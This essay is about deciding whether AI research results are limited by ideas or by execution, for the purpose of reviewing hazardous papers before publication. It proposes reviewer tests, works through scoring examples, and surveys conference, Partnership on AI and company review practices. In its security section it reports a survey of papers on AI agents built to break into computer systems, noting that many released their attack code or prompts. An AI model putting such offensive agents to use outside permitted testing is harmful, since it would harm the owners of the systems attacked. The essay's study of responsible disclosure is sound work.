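OpenAI disclosed much less about o1, which it announced in September 2024. It published test scores and said it had used reinforcement learning to train the model to reason at length before answering, but it withheld the training recipe, the code, the weights and the model's full reasoning. About four months later, DeepSeek published R1 with its recipe and weights.

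DeepSeek's release shows that withholding a method may protect it for only a few months against a capable rival. DeepSeek's publication alone was enough to make the general approach available to everyone, even though OpenAI had withheld its method.

It does not show that o1 caused R1. DeepSeek's researchers had published GRPO, the algorithm at the centre of the R1 recipe, before OpenAI announced o1, so they may already have been heading for the same result. It would help to know when they first tried training on rewards alone and when managers assigned a large share of the company's chips to it. If managers assigned the chips a few weeks after OpenAI's announcement, o1 probably affected DeepSeek as GPT-3 affected Google.

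o1 was also not a pure existence proof, because OpenAI named reinforcement learning, which revealed part of the insight and let rivals skip many less promising approaches. Testing how much it helps rivals to know only that something works would require a case in which the developer disclosed nothing about its method.

One success also cannot show how often an existence proof is enough for another group to reproduce a result. Many groups saw o1's scores, and the ones that failed to match them attracted no attention. DeepSeek had a very large base model and the computing power to train it further, which very few of those groups had.

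The Berkeley team, a smaller group, reported its success with the number puzzle only after DeepSeek's R1 paper, although o1 had been out for months. So o1 may have been enough for DeepSeek while smaller groups still needed R1.

### One label for each group of readers

Whether the GPT-3 paper is idea-limited or execution-limited depends on who reads it. The table shows how the two terms applied to four groups in 2020.

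| Readers | What they lacked | Label for the GPT-3 paper | What the paper gave them |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind and Google | Confidence that scaling would repay its cost | Idea-limited | A start perhaps six months sooner |
| Wealthy companies with less experience of large models, such as Meta | Some of the skill needed at that scale | Execution-limited, but within reach | A goal, a design and settings to copy |
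| EleutherAI | Chips, and possibly skill | Execution-limited | A goal and settings to copy, but no means of reaching full size |
| People who wanted to mass-produce fake text | Nearly everything needed to build a model | Execution-limited | Almost nothing, unless somebody released a model |

A reviewer who averaged over all readers would have called the paper execution-limited, since only a handful of its thousands of readers could act on it. That label would have been a good guide to the risk of fake text but misleading about the paper's effect on the pace of AI development.

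Whether a result is idea-limited or execution-limited also changes with time. Cottier estimates that the compute for a final training run of this kind cost about $12 million for GPT-3 and $1.7 million for OPT-175B two years later. Better chips account for part of the drop, and published methods and software such as Nvidia's Megatron-LM also made the work easier. By 2024, Meta was using more than 120 times as many operations to train Llama 3 as OpenAI had used for GPT-3. Every major developer now knows that scaling works, so a paper showing only that would barely change what any of them does.

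A reviewer needs to consider only the groups that could do serious harm with a result. A reviewer who considered every reader might always find one for whom the paper is idea-limited, and then every paper would look hazardous. There may be few groups that could do serious harm, and some of them may already have the idea. For example, the GPT-3 paper gave DeepMind's managers no new idea if they were about to approve the same project in June 2020.

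## How could a reviewer tell the two kinds apart?

A reviewer reading a draft of the GPT-3 paper would have had to predict which readers could act on it and whether it would tell them anything new. Five tests can inform that judgement. The layer test, the small-scale test and the blind reproduction trial estimate p, the chance that a member of a given group can use the result after publication. The surprise test estimates q, the chance that they would have the result anyway, and the adoption forecast estimates whether anybody will want it. For each test, the reviewer has to name a group of readers. Researchers have tried parts of most of these tests, but nobody seems to have used all five together to screen papers.

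### What can a group do with each layer?

In the layer test, the reviewer asks what a competent member of each group could do with only the title and abstract, then with the full text, and then with the text and its code. At each layer, the reviewer also estimates how long the work would take and what it would cost. The result is idea-limited for a group that could get most of the benefit from the abstract, and execution-limited for a group that would be stuck even with the code.

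Most results fall between the two kinds, and the reviewer learns most by finding how much of the work a group would need to see before it could use the result. An expert in programming Nvidia's chips might have been able to start work on FlashAttention from the abstract, while most users needed the finished program. If the only group that causes concern is one that needs the code, researchers can publish the paper and withhold the code.

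The test fails when the useful insight is somewhere the reviewer does not look. Engineers write abstracts about the system they built, and a finding that others could use with much less equipment may get only one paragraph near the end. Meta's finding that copies of a model can drop out and rejoin appears in a paper mostly about restarting after failures. An insight can be even harder to find in code, like the trick for skipping outsized updates that Marin's team took from another project's program. To catch such cases, the reviewer can list every finding that would be useful by itself, one sentence each, and run the test on each.

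Titles and announcements can reveal the idea before anyone decides what to withhold. Anybody who saw the title *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* knew what to try and what result to expect, so withholding the rest of the paper would have kept very little secret. The first layer should also include press releases and public demonstrations, since an announcement like OpenAI's for o1 can reveal part of the method.

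Hindsight also distorts the answers. Once a reviewer has read the whole paper, the steps missing from the abstract seem obvious, so the reviewer can no longer judge what the abstract conveys. The reviewer can show the abstract to somebody who has seen nothing else of the paper, ask them for a one-page plan for getting the result, and count how many of the paper's steps are in the plan.

### Does the gain appear in a small model?

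The small-scale test compares a new method with the old one in models that a small group can afford to train. If the new method wins there, many readers can check it, adjust it and use it. Researchers usually measure such an improvement as a *compute-equivalent gain*:

gain = C_old / C_new

where C_old and C_new are the amounts of compute that the old and new methods need to reach the same performance. A gain of 2 means that the new method needs half as much. A *compute-independent advance* has about the same gain at every scale. The gain of a *compute-dependent advance* grows with scale, and it may be below 1 in small models, where the method looks like a mistake.

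Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, sorted seven well-known techniques into these two kinds and tested five of them on two small copies of GPT-2, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. They trained every version for 50,000 steps, then divided 50,000 by the number of steps each modified model needed to match the unmodified model's final loss. If a modified model never matched it, they compared how many steps the two models took to reach the modified model's best loss.

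Layer normalization keeps the numbers inside the network in a steady range, and rotary position embedding encodes how far apart two tokens are. Multi-query attention saves memory by sharing part of the attention calculation, and in sparse attention each token attends to only some of the earlier ones.

| Technique | Expected kind | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
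| Layer normalization | Compute-independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position embedding | Compute-independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | Compute-independent | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| These three together | Compute-independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | Compute-dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | Compute-dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |

FlashAttention's gain is close to 1 because it does the same calculation faster. It cut training time from 106 to 83 minutes for the smaller model and from 484 to 320 minutes for the larger one.

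The results broadly match the expected pattern, but they are weak evidence for it. The two model sizes differ only by a factor of about two, and the larger model was not trained for the roughly 600,000 steps that full training would have taken. The gains from the compute-independent techniques shrank as the model grew, and by this measure the compute-dependent ones never beat the baseline. But some of the reported gains conflict with the losses in the same table. In the larger model, sparse attention (3.418) and multi-query attention (3.535) both reached a lower loss than the baseline (3.542), so by the team's own definition their gains should be at least 1. If the losses are right, the case for calling these techniques compute-dependent is stronger than the reported gains suggest.

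Multi-query attention also shows that the test can only detect a benefit the reviewer thinks to measure. Its inventor found that it barely changed training speed but cut the time to generate each token from 46 microseconds to 3.8. A reviewer who compared only training runs would have missed the faster generation.

### How much progress depends on scale?

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, asked how much of the past improvement in training methods would have been available to someone with little compute. They started from Ho and colleagues' estimate that better algorithms made training about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023.

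They first changed the components of a small transformer one at a time, including its normalization, position encoding and optimizer, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach a fixed loss. Each change introduced since 2017 reduced the compute by a factor of less than 2. Together with the switch to the transformer from the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time, the changes reduced it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate factors gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap.

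The team then trained three designs at many sizes: a modern transformer, a transformer without the later improvements, and an LSTM. The transformers had between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters, and the final experiments took three days on eight older Nvidia GPUs. For each design the team fitted a curve

L − L₀ = A · C^(−α)

where L is the loss, L₀ is a floor of 1.9 that no model can get below because text is never fully predictable, C is compute and A is a constant. The exponent α, which shows how quickly a design improves with compute, was 0.093 for the modern transformer, 0.089 for the older one and 0.067 for the LSTM. The two transformers improve at almost the same rate, so the changes between them are close to compute-independent. The LSTM improves more slowly, so the gap keeps widening.

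The transformer's gain over the LSTM grows in proportion to C^(1 − 0.067/0.093), or about C^0.28, where C is the LSTM's compute, so each tenfold increase in C nearly doubles the gain. In the experiments, the gain was 7.9 at an easy target loss and 29 at a harder one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated it to about 77 at 2017 compute levels and 352 at 2023 levels.

The team found one other large gain that depended on scale, a 3.7-fold improvement by 2023 from changing how compute was split between model size and amount of text. Everything else in their reconstruction contributed 2.6-fold. Multiplied together, all the gains come to about 3,360-fold, and the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of that on a logarithmic scale. At small scale, the team found less than a hundredfold gain, even after adding generous estimates for better data and other changes they did not test.

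The extrapolated figures are sensitive to assumptions. Changing the difference between the two exponents by a quarter, while holding the measured loss at 10¹⁶ operations fixed, moves the total from 3,360 to between 485 and 35,860. Researchers have also put much less work into scaling LSTMs than transformers, and better LSTM settings might narrow the gap. The finding that most of the progress came from the two scale-dependent changes held up better when the team varied their assumptions.

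A reviewer should measure the gain at several sizes and see whether it rises. A single measurement at the smallest size would have shown that the transformer was useful but would not have suggested a gain in the hundreds. Gundlach and colleagues also warn that some methods may do worse than existing ones at small scale and better at large scale.

### Running the small test properly

Small models are hard to tune, and a badly tuned test can make a good method look useless. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, trained models with between 4 million and 34 million parameters and used them to predict the loss of a model with 268 million. With 4 combinations of hyperparameters at each size, they saw no regular relationship between scale and loss. The relationship was clear with 64 combinations and accurate with 256. Larger models are less sensitive to hyperparameters.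 About 8% of randomly chosen settings came close to the best loss at 4 million parameters, and 28% did at 134 million.

This much tuning is practical because the smallest models train in under an hour on one GPU. If a comparison tried only a few settings and found no gain, a reviewer should not conclude anything from that. A gain can also mislead if the researchers tuned their own method more carefully than the baseline.

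Lourie and colleagues tried their procedure on an old dispute about where to put a transformer's normalization layers. The original 2017 transformer had them after each block of calculation, and in 2018 other researchers moved them before it. A 2019 study found the newer position better in most settings but worse for translation with plenty of data, and a theoretical paper largely settled the matter in 2020. Lourie and colleagues compared the two positions at three sizes, with 128 to 512 settings each, using about as much compute as five training runs of a billion-parameter model. The newer position was easier to tune and did better across the sizes they tested.

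Beyond those sizes, the answer depended on whether both designs were assumed to approach the same lowest possible loss. If they were, the newer one stayed ahead, but if each had its own limit, the older one eventually overtook it. Lourie and colleagues found that predictions are reliable near the measured sizes and that small errors grow quickly further out. Their method also works only for changes to the model, because changing the training text breaks the link between loss and ability that the method relies on.

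There is less evidence on reinforcement learning, the kind of training behind R1. In August 2026, Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* described signs that such training works poorly below a certain scale but found no study that measured its gain at different scales. Forethought also cites work on filtering training data, where the benefit shrank as compute grew until it was better not to filter. So a gain in a small model can disappear in a large one.

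### Is a result that needs scale hard to copy?

A method may help only at large scale and still be simple to state and copy. The better division of compute that Gundlach and colleagues studied is an example. In 2020, OpenAI's scaling laws implied that developers should use most of any extra compute for a larger model and the rest for more text. In 2022, DeepMind's researchers found that model size and the amount of text should grow at the same rate. Anyone training a model could apply this finding by changing those two numbers.

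By Gundlach and colleagues' formula, switching to the 2022 advice gives a gain of a factor of about 1.0 at 10¹⁹ operations and 1.2 at 10²⁰, so a small test would have shown almost no benefit. The factor reaches 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²² and about 11 at 3.1 × 10²³, the compute that OpenAI used for GPT-3. The calculation assumes that the 2022 advice is correct and that developers had been following the earlier advice, which is unclear for many models. Even so, a developer with that much compute needed to learn only one sentence, so the result was idea-limited for that developer, though useless to a university group.

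The small-scale test shows which groups have enough compute to benefit, and the layer test shows how much those groups would still have to work out. A reviewer who saw no gain in small models and concluded that the paper was execution-limited would have cleared the 2022 finding without noticing how much it could help the largest developers.

Compute also changes q. Forethought argues that scale-dependent methods become easier to discover as experiments grow, because their gains become large enough to see even in a poor implementation. Somebody who built a clumsy transformer in 2026 would see at once that it beat an LSTM. Withholding such a method therefore gains less time when developers are rapidly adding chips.

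### Can a team rebuild the result from part of the paper?

A blind reproduction trial replaces the reviewer's guess about p with an experiment. The reviewer recruits people who resemble the group of concern and have not seen the paper. One team gets only the problem and the best existing method, another gets the abstract as well, and a third gets the full text. All have the same time and compute. For each team, the reviewer records how long it took and what share of the improvement it recovered:

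share recovered = (team's score − old score) / (paper's score − old score)

If the old method scores 40, the paper's method 60 and the team's version 55, the team has recovered 75%.

The team that gets only the problem is the most important part of the design, because its success rate estimates q. Subtracting that rate from the success rate of the teams given the abstract or the paper estimates p − q, the increase in ability that publication would bring. Without the problem-only team, a reviewer who sees another team rebuild a method in three days cannot tell whether the paper helped or the problem was easy.

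People have run informal versions of this trial. In 2019, while OpenAI was withholding the larger versions of GPT-2, two master's students at Brown University rebuilt and released a version of it. According to Shevlane and Dafoe, they wanted to show that a malicious group could easily do the same and that withholding the model was futile. Their success shows that the published description was enough for one pair of students, but not how many other pairs would have succeeded, and there was no comparison team working without the paper.

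An AI agent can take the place of a human team. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025), which gives agents written hints about known improvements to a small training program, is one template for such a trial. Agents are cheap enough to run many times, and a few trials are weak evidence. If three teams out of three fail, the true chance of success could still be as high as 63% (at the 95% confidence level), and after ten failures out of ten it could still be as high as 26%.

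The trial has other weaknesses. An agent may have read about the method during training, and a person may have heard rumours, so either can seem to work out what they already knew. Telling the comparison team that a solution exists raises their success rate, though the reviewer can reduce this effect by mixing in problems with no known solution. A team that fails in two weeks might succeed in six months. The trial also shows the result to more people, which is a risk if the result is dangerous.

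Nobody will pay for a full-size trial of a method that needs thousands of chips. The reviewer could ask the teams for a detailed plan or a scaled-down version and have engineers who have done similar work look for mistakes. But success at small scale would not prove that the method works at full size, as Marin's engineers found when they scaled up their recipe.

### Were other researchers close?

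The surprise test estimates q from evidence about other people's work. The reviewer looks for earlier papers that come close to the idea and similar work from about the same time, and asks the researchers how much they fear being scooped. For FlashAttention, the reviewer would have found Rabe and Staats's method, published five months earlier, and should have expected somebody to produce a similar program soon.

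In a more careful version, the reviewer describes the problem to experts who have not seen the paper and asks each to list the five approaches they would try first. If the paper's idea is on most of the lists, q is high for any group with similar experts.

The reviewer has to ask separately whether people had thought of the idea and whether they would have expected it to work. In 2020, researchers knew how to make a language model larger, but few expected the benefits that GPT-3 showed. Both positions for the normalization layers in a transformer were in print by 2018, and researchers took about two more years to decide which was better. A paper that only reports which of several known options works can still give the last thing needed to a reader who could not try them all.

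Experts seem to be poor at predicting which ideas will work. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), 25 experts saw pairs of ideas, such as two ways of getting round a model's safeguards, and predicted which would score better on a set of tests. On ideas about language processing, a specially trained AI system chose correctly 64.4% of the time and beat the experts by a large margin, so the experts cannot have done much better than guessing. Standard models of the time, such as OpenAI's o3, did no better than chance on the full set of pairs. If experts find such choices hard, results that confirm a known idea are more informative than they appear.

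Hindsight is the main danger in this test. Once people know an idea works, many remember having thought of it, so the reviewer should collect their lists before revealing the answer. The reviewer also cannot see what closed laboratories have found, so an idea that looks new in the published literature may be years old at the companies most able to use it.

### Will anybody use it?

In the adoption forecast, several experts each give a probability that a named group will use the result within, say, a year. The reviewer later checks what happened and scores each forecast by its squared error. A forecaster who said 60% scores 0.16 if the group uses the result and 0.36 if it does not, and a lower average is better. After a few dozen papers, the reviewer would know whose forecasts to trust.

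The closest available evidence concerns which ideas perform better, and it is mixed. The specially trained system that beat the 25 experts was right 77% of the time on its full set of pairs. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), researchers collected 11,488 pairs of ideas from 724 public rankings and trained small models to pick the winner, and the best approach reached 77.1%. But both studies tested predictions of benchmark scores, not of adoption. FlashAttention spread partly because its developers released good code, which a forecast based on test scores would miss. Nobody seems to have measured how well experts predict adoption.

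Even a good forecaster would raise many false alarms. Suppose 1 paper in 50 finds users who matter, and a forecaster flags 77% of those papers and passes 77% of the others. Of 1,000 papers, 20 would find such users. The forecaster would flag about 15 of them, along with about 225 others. Only about 6% of the flagged papers would find users who matter, though that is about three times the rate among all papers.

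Checking the forecasts also takes work. *Who is leading in AI?* (2023) traced each innovation to the earliest paper that introduced it and recorded which of the ten largest documented language models had adopted it. Self-citation can skew such counts. DeepSeek had developed five of the 17 innovations in Barnett's catalogue for DeepSeek-V3, and he warns that developers are more likely to cite their own work. The counts would also miss secret users, including most criminals, so a low recorded rate of adoption does not prove that nobody dangerous has adopted the method.

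### What does a wrong label cost?

A reviewer may mistake an idea-limited paper for an execution-limited one and approve it, or hold back an execution-limited paper for fear that anyone could use it. When the result is harmful, the first mistake is worse, because nobody can withdraw an idea once people have read it, and readers may use it within days. A paper held back by mistake can still appear a few months later, though in the meantime its authors may lose credit to a rival, and defenders or other scientists may have to work without the result.

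Suppose that wrongly clearing a harmful idea-limited paper costs 100 units and holding back a harmless paper costs 10. If P is the chance that the paper is harmful and idea-limited, the reviewer should hold it when

100 · P > 10 · (1 − P)

which is true when P is above about 9%. The reviewer does not have to be sure, or even to think it likely, that the paper is dangerous.

But this does not justify holding back every paper that looks suspicious. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 papers are harmful and idea-limited, and that clearing a harmful paper does 100 units of harm while holding back a harmless one does 10. Clearing all the papers does 2,000 units of harm. If a test catches 16 of the 20 harmful papers but also flags a fifth of the other 980, the reviewer clears 4 harmful papers and holds back 196 harmless ones, for a total of 2,360 units. The test is worse than clearing everything because only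 7.5% of the papers it flags are harmful. If it flagged only a tenth of the harmless papers, the total would fall to 1,380. When few papers are dangerous, reducing false alarms can matter more than catching the last few harmful papers.

### A scoring sheet for two invented papers

The sheet below does not come from a published source, and nobody has tested it. The reviewer fills it in separately for each group of readers and each finding in the paper.

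| Test | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer | The group is stuck even with the code | The group needs the full text or the code | One sentence is enough |
| Small-scale | The gain appears only beyond the group's compute | Unclear or untested | The gain appears at a scale the group can reach |
| Reproduction | A similar team fails | A similar team recovers most of the gain in three months | It does so in two weeks |
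| Surprise | Others already have the result or are about to | Others have done related work | Nobody seems close |
| Adoption forecast | Below 10% within a year | 10% to 50% | Above 50% |

The reviewer adds the points for the layer, small-scale and reproduction tests to get a score for ease of use, from 0 to 6. Multiplying this score by the points for surprise and then by the points for adoption gives a total from 0 to 24. A result therefore scores zero if a group already has it, cannot use it or does not want it, however well it does on the other tests.

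The first invented paper is a two-page recipe for training models on problems with checkable answers. It advises training only on problems that the model solves about half the time, which halves the compute needed. The second is a 40-page account of how a company trained a model across 10,000 chips in two buildings joined by a slow connection. Most of it concerns scheduling, networking and hardware failures. One paragraph reports a one-line correction, which the engineers checked on 64 chips, that lets a model learn normally even when some machines' results arrive hundreds of steps late.

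Two groups of readers matter here: small groups with about 64 chips and ten skilled staff, and large developers with more than 10,000 chips.

| Finding and group | Layer | Small-scale | Reproduction | Surprise | Adoption | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe, small groups | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 12 |
| Recipe, large developers | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 or 1 | 1 | 0 or 6 |
| 10,000-chip method, small groups | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
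| 10,000-chip method, large developers | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| One-line correction, small groups | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 12 |

The recipe gets full marks for ease of use because its main point fits in a sentence and it works in small models. It gets only 1 point for surprise because Zeng and colleagues had already reported that such training fails when the problems are too hard. Large developers may be secretly using something like it, so their total is either 0 or 6, and the reviewer cannot tell which.

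A reviewer who scored the second paper as a whole would have given it 0 for small groups and 4 for large developers, and probably cleared it. Scored separately, the one-line correction gets 12, as much as the recipe. It might matter more than the recipe, because small groups could use it to pool chips in different places. Barnett warns that progress in such distributed training could significantly weaken rules that limit training above a certain scale. The company could publish the paper without the paragraph containing the correction, but it would also have to keep the correction out of the title and public talks.

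A single answer can change the sheet's total sharply. If a forecaster lowered the estimated chance that small groups would adopt the recipe from 60% to 5%, the total would drop from 12 to 0, even though the recipe would be just as easy to use. Because a wrong zero clears a paper, the reviewer should give a zero only with evidence, such as a named earlier paper that contains the idea, and otherwise give a 1.

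The total also leaves out how likely each group is to misuse the result (m) and how much damage it could do (h). A score of 4 for a few large developers may mean more harm than a score of 12 for hundreds of small groups, so the reviewer should compare totals only within the same group of readers.

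## How have risky papers been reviewed in practice?

Virologists argued about publishing a result without its method several years before AI researchers did. In 2011, teams in Rotterdam and Wisconsin prepared papers on versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The US government's biosecurity advisers asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to print the conclusions but leave out the details needed to repeat the experiments. In March 2012, after the teams revised their papers, the advisers changed their minds, and both journals published the papers in full that year.

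Cutting the methods, as the first request asked, could have stopped only groups in the Goldilocks zone, which could follow the methods but not work them out. Any well-equipped flu laboratory already knew from news of the result that the work could be done, and could have worked out most of what the cuts hid. For a person with no laboratory, the result was execution-limited even with the full paper. The cuts would also have kept the details from scientists who wanted to know which changes to look for in wild viruses.

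The Partnership on AI, an organisation through which companies and researchers develop advice on AI, includes the affair among the precedents that AI researchers could learn from. Another precedent is a 2018 paper on making horsepox, which a journal published although microbiologists feared it could help someone recreate smallpox. The Partnership concludes that biologists have not settled how to publish such work.

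Physicists had earlier tried to hold back whole papers. In 1939, Leo Szilard and his colleagues had just found evidence that a nuclear chain reaction was possible, and Szilard feared that Nazi Germany would build an atomic bomb. As Shevlane recounts, they arranged to send papers on fission to *Physical Review*, which would record the date it received each one and print it later, so that physicists could keep their results secret without losing credit for them. The scheme failed because a French team published the key result in *Nature*. Such a scheme could protect the idea as well as the method, but only if everyone close to the result joined in.

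### What can a conference refuse?

AI researchers publish mainly through conferences, which choose papers by peer review. In 2020, NeurIPS, one of the largest, added separate ethics reviewers to assess papers that its technical reviewers had flagged, and asked authors to describe how their work might affect society. The organisers were responding to complaints about papers from the year before, including one on generating a picture of a person's face from a recording of their voice.

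For his thesis, Shevlane interviewed one of the organisers and studied the reviews of 14 papers. In 2020, the ethics reviewers examined 13 papers, and the conference rejected four of them. It accepted about 1,900 papers in all that year. In 2021, it had 105 ethics reviewers and rejected one paper on ethical grounds, compared with nearly 7,000 on academic grounds. It accepted eight others on condition that the authors made changes.

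The changes were usually to the wording. One of the eight papers described how to identify people from the way they play chess, and implied that the same approach could work on other traces of behaviour, such as writing style. The organisers asked for more discussion of the ethics. The authors added a section arguing that researchers should study identification in a harmless setting first, and the conference accepted the paper without changes to the method. Another paper, on steering the output of language models, included a warning copied almost word for word from its reviewer.

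Ethics reviewers at NeurIPS asked whether authors had thought enough about the harm their papers might cause, and the organisers described the process as educational. Reviewers did not have to estimate how likely a paper was to cause harm, who could use it, or what else those people would need. Ethics review therefore did not separate ideas from the means of carrying them out. In Shevlane's view, it was never mainly a way of stopping dangerous methods from spreading.

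He traces this to the conference system itself, first because reviewers judge one paper at a time. The 1986 paper on backpropagation, the procedure that nearly all neural networks use to learn, has contributed to every later application of the technology, but only after researchers combined it with other methods and far more compute. A reviewer in 1986 could not have connected it to any particular harm. NeurIPS let authors skip the discussion of social impact if their work was very theoretical or too general to have a foreseeable application. That exemption could cover a general improvement in training, which may work in models of every size and be easy to copy.

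Reviewing papers one at a time also discouraged authors from discussing the largest risks. In a submission to another conference, ICLR, one team wrote that their work was relevant to building AI as capable as people, and that such AI might escape human control. A reviewer asked them to stick to the implications of their own paper, and they replaced the passage with a statement that they could foresee no negative social impact. A researcher whom Shevlane calls Khal said that authors also avoid anything that might annoy a reviewer, so they write about uncontroversial subjects such as climate change.

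Shevlane's objection about single papers is strongest when harm builds up over many publications. It is weaker for a paper with one idea that people can use immediately, such as chain-of-thought prompting, because a reviewer could have judged what that paper would add.

A second difficulty is that the conference can only accept or reject. A safety researcher told Shevlane that the most dangerous papers would roughly be the best ones, because they add most to what AI can do. A conference that rejected those would lose its purpose, and its members would not tolerate having even half their papers rejected on ethical grounds. NeurIPS gave the GPT-3 paper a Best Paper award in 2020, though OpenAI had delayed publishing it for fear of speeding up the field.

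Rejecting the GPT-3 paper would have achieved little, because it had been public for months by the time of the conference. Authors often post a preprint, a version that anyone can read, while reviewers are still considering the paper, and conferences generally tolerate this. The ethics reviewers could still affect a career or the wording of the final version, but they could not withhold the idea.

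Shevlane's other main criticism is that researchers do not know who uses their work and cannot stop them. Authors can add a warning, as they did for a method of reconstructing medical scans that an ethics reviewer thought unready for patients, but users can ignore it. Authors lose any influence over an idea-limited method when the paper appears, but they may keep some over an execution-limited one because readers need their code, trained model or help. Conference review did not take this difference into account.

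### Releasing a result in parts

In its public account of the project, the Partnership on AI asks to what extent people who want to cause harm are "bottlenecked by ideas vs resources". It raises the question because a published discussion of possible misuse might itself give somebody an idea, and it suggests that authors could send the discussion to reviewers without publishing it.

After consulting researchers across the field, the Partnership issued six recommendations for individual researchers, heads of research, and conferences and journals. According to Shevlane, the Partnership's white paper counts research that changes how the whole field works as potentially higher risk. The supporting guide describes ways to release a project in parts. A researcher might publish an insight without the trained model that demonstrates it, or a useful model without the full system used to train it.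 They might also wait until protective measures are ready, a date announced in advance arrives, or another group is about to publish something similar, or share the work first with a few trusted people.

If most readers lack only the insight, publishing the insight alone withholds almost nothing. The Partnership aims for partial release to make misuse harder and give others time to prepare, but doesn't expect it to prevent misuse permanently.

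The Partnership lists several ways such plans could fail. While an organisation delays its system to work on protection, a competitor might launch a similar one without any. If the organisation publishes only the parts it considers safe, a student might reconstruct the rest. A researcher who keeps quiet might lose the credit, because nobody offers a way to register a discovery without publishing it. Szilard's arrangement with *Physical Review* was meant to solve this last problem.

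Computer security researchers who find a flaw in a program have long told its maker and waited before publishing. AI researchers often cannot do this because nobody could fix the problem. For example, a method for making convincing fake videos exploits how people see, which no company can repair. The researcher could warn people who work on detecting fakes, but somebody would have to check who they were, and asking for suitable people would reveal that the method existed.

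Choosing reviewers raises the same difficulty. The people best able to judge a new training method are usually working on similar methods, often for a rival. The Partnership proposes a pool of experts, from which a suitable few would be chosen for each case and bound by strict confidentiality agreements. Such an agreement can stop reviewers from sharing a paper, but a reviewer who learns that a certain change halves the cost of training will still find it hard not to think of it in their own work. This matters less for an execution-limited project, because a few hours with the paper would not give a reviewer the skill or chips needed to carry it out. The Partnership suggests a small panel that includes people from outside the subject. This would limit how many competitors see the idea, though the panel might miss some of the ways to use it.

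### Offensive agents and their code

In computer security, many researchers publish software that a criminal could use directly. Happe and Cito (2026), in *Recognition Without Mitigation*, examined 54 papers from 2023 to 2026 on AI agents that break into computer systems. The agents are meant for penetration testing, in which the owner permits an attack to find weaknesses in the system. Happe and Cito recorded how each paper dealt with eleven ethical questions drawn from a well-known set of research principles and the rules of security conferences.

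They found that 57% of the papers acknowledged that somebody could misuse the agent, but only 15% reported a specific countermeasure, such as restricting access to the code or explaining how to defend against AI attackers. Counting general advice, such as securing systems better, raises the 15% to 33%. By contrast, 91% described how the researchers had kept the agent from doing damage during the experiment itself.

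In half the papers, the authors released their code or printed the prompts that drive the attacks. Most of these agents automated known attacks, and only one paper reported a new vulnerability. Readers mainly gained the convenience of a working program, so withholding the code could have let the authors publish the idea without also supplying the means to carry it out. The authors said in only four papers that they had withheld the code or restricted access to it for security reasons. In 23 others, they did not mention whether it was available.

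Authors who released code or prompts acknowledged the danger more often (70%) than those who did not (44%). Those who released them may have felt more need to justify themselves, or authors who never planned a release may not have considered the danger. Either way, authors who acknowledged that an agent was dangerous were no more likely to keep it private.

Happe and Cito counted only what authors reported, and some researchers may have kept their code private for safety without saying so. But even if every unexplained absence of code and all general advice counted as countermeasures, only 70% of the papers would have any. Withholding code may also do little to prevent misuse, since a competent programmer who reads that such an agent works might build another. The agent's power depends on its language model, and only two of the 54 papers acknowledged that better models would make the agent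 more open to abuse.

Security conferences have since tightened their rules. Happe and Cito compared the 2026 requirements of six conferences, all of which reserve the right to reject papers that do not meet their ethics rules. USENIX Security has the strictest rules and requires authors to list their countermeasures or the risks they have left untreated. Only 37% of the 54 papers had the separate ethics section that USENIX Security and one other conference now require. But Happe and Cito predict that authors could meet most of the rules by writing more about the danger without doing more to reduce it. They recommend that conferences ask authors directly how they will release their software and what defenders can do.

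### Review inside companies

Unlike a conference, a company can stop a paper before anyone outside has seen it. It can also publish a paper but keep the model on its own servers, as OpenAI did with GPT-3. OpenAI staff told Shevlane that the company had also delayed its papers on scaling laws.

Robin, the employee who compared models to compressed compute, described how staff decided whether to publish risky papers. For the scaling papers, they considered that publishing would make the study of neural networks more scientific, which might help safety, but might also persuade others, including governments, to buy more computing power and race each other. Robin said people could make abstract arguments either way and it was hard to decide between them. The staff looked at how outsiders had received similar papers, but every paper was different. The authors also had a career interest in publishing.

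OpenAI's staff had no measurement to settle the argument. They would at least have learned what they disagreed about if they had estimated, with something like the tests described earlier, which groups had the chips but doubted that scaling was worthwhile.

Microsoft researchers worried that their chatbot, DialoGPT, would write offensive text, so they released the model without the code that produces its replies. Without that code, the model was unusable, but anyone who found a substitute online could use the model for any purpose. Shevlane argues that this kind of partial release cannot restrict a model to good uses. The missing code was a small, standard component, so it was easy to replace. Withholding the weights would have been far more effective.

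According to the Partnership on AI, a company that reviews papers before release reduces its chance of causing harm, and of the lawsuits and bad publicity that follow, and reassures its staff. But researchers might avoid review if it is slow, and small organisations may be unable to afford it. Able young researchers may also prefer an employer who lets them publish everything. The Partnership suggests a quick check that lets harmless papers through, with careful review for the rest.

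It also warns that a company could present a strict release policy as social responsibility when its real purpose is to protect intellectual property. This problem is hardest to solve for idea-limited results, because a method that a rival could adopt in a week is both the most valuable to keep secret and, if the argument for weighing the bottleneck is right, the most hazardous to publish. A company that cared only about profit and one that cared only about safety would often withhold the same paper, so the decision is weak evidence of the motive. The company's choices when the two motives conflict would be better evidence. If it withholds a hazardous result that has no commercial value, or publishes a safety method that would help its competitors, profit alone probably doesn't explain the choice.

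Company review can also err toward release. The Partnership points out that a company may gain market power by giving away software that other firms come to depend on. Reviewers who report to the same managers as the product team may then approve a release too readily. Outsiders can rarely check for either kind of error because they cannot see the papers a company withholds.

### Limits set by states

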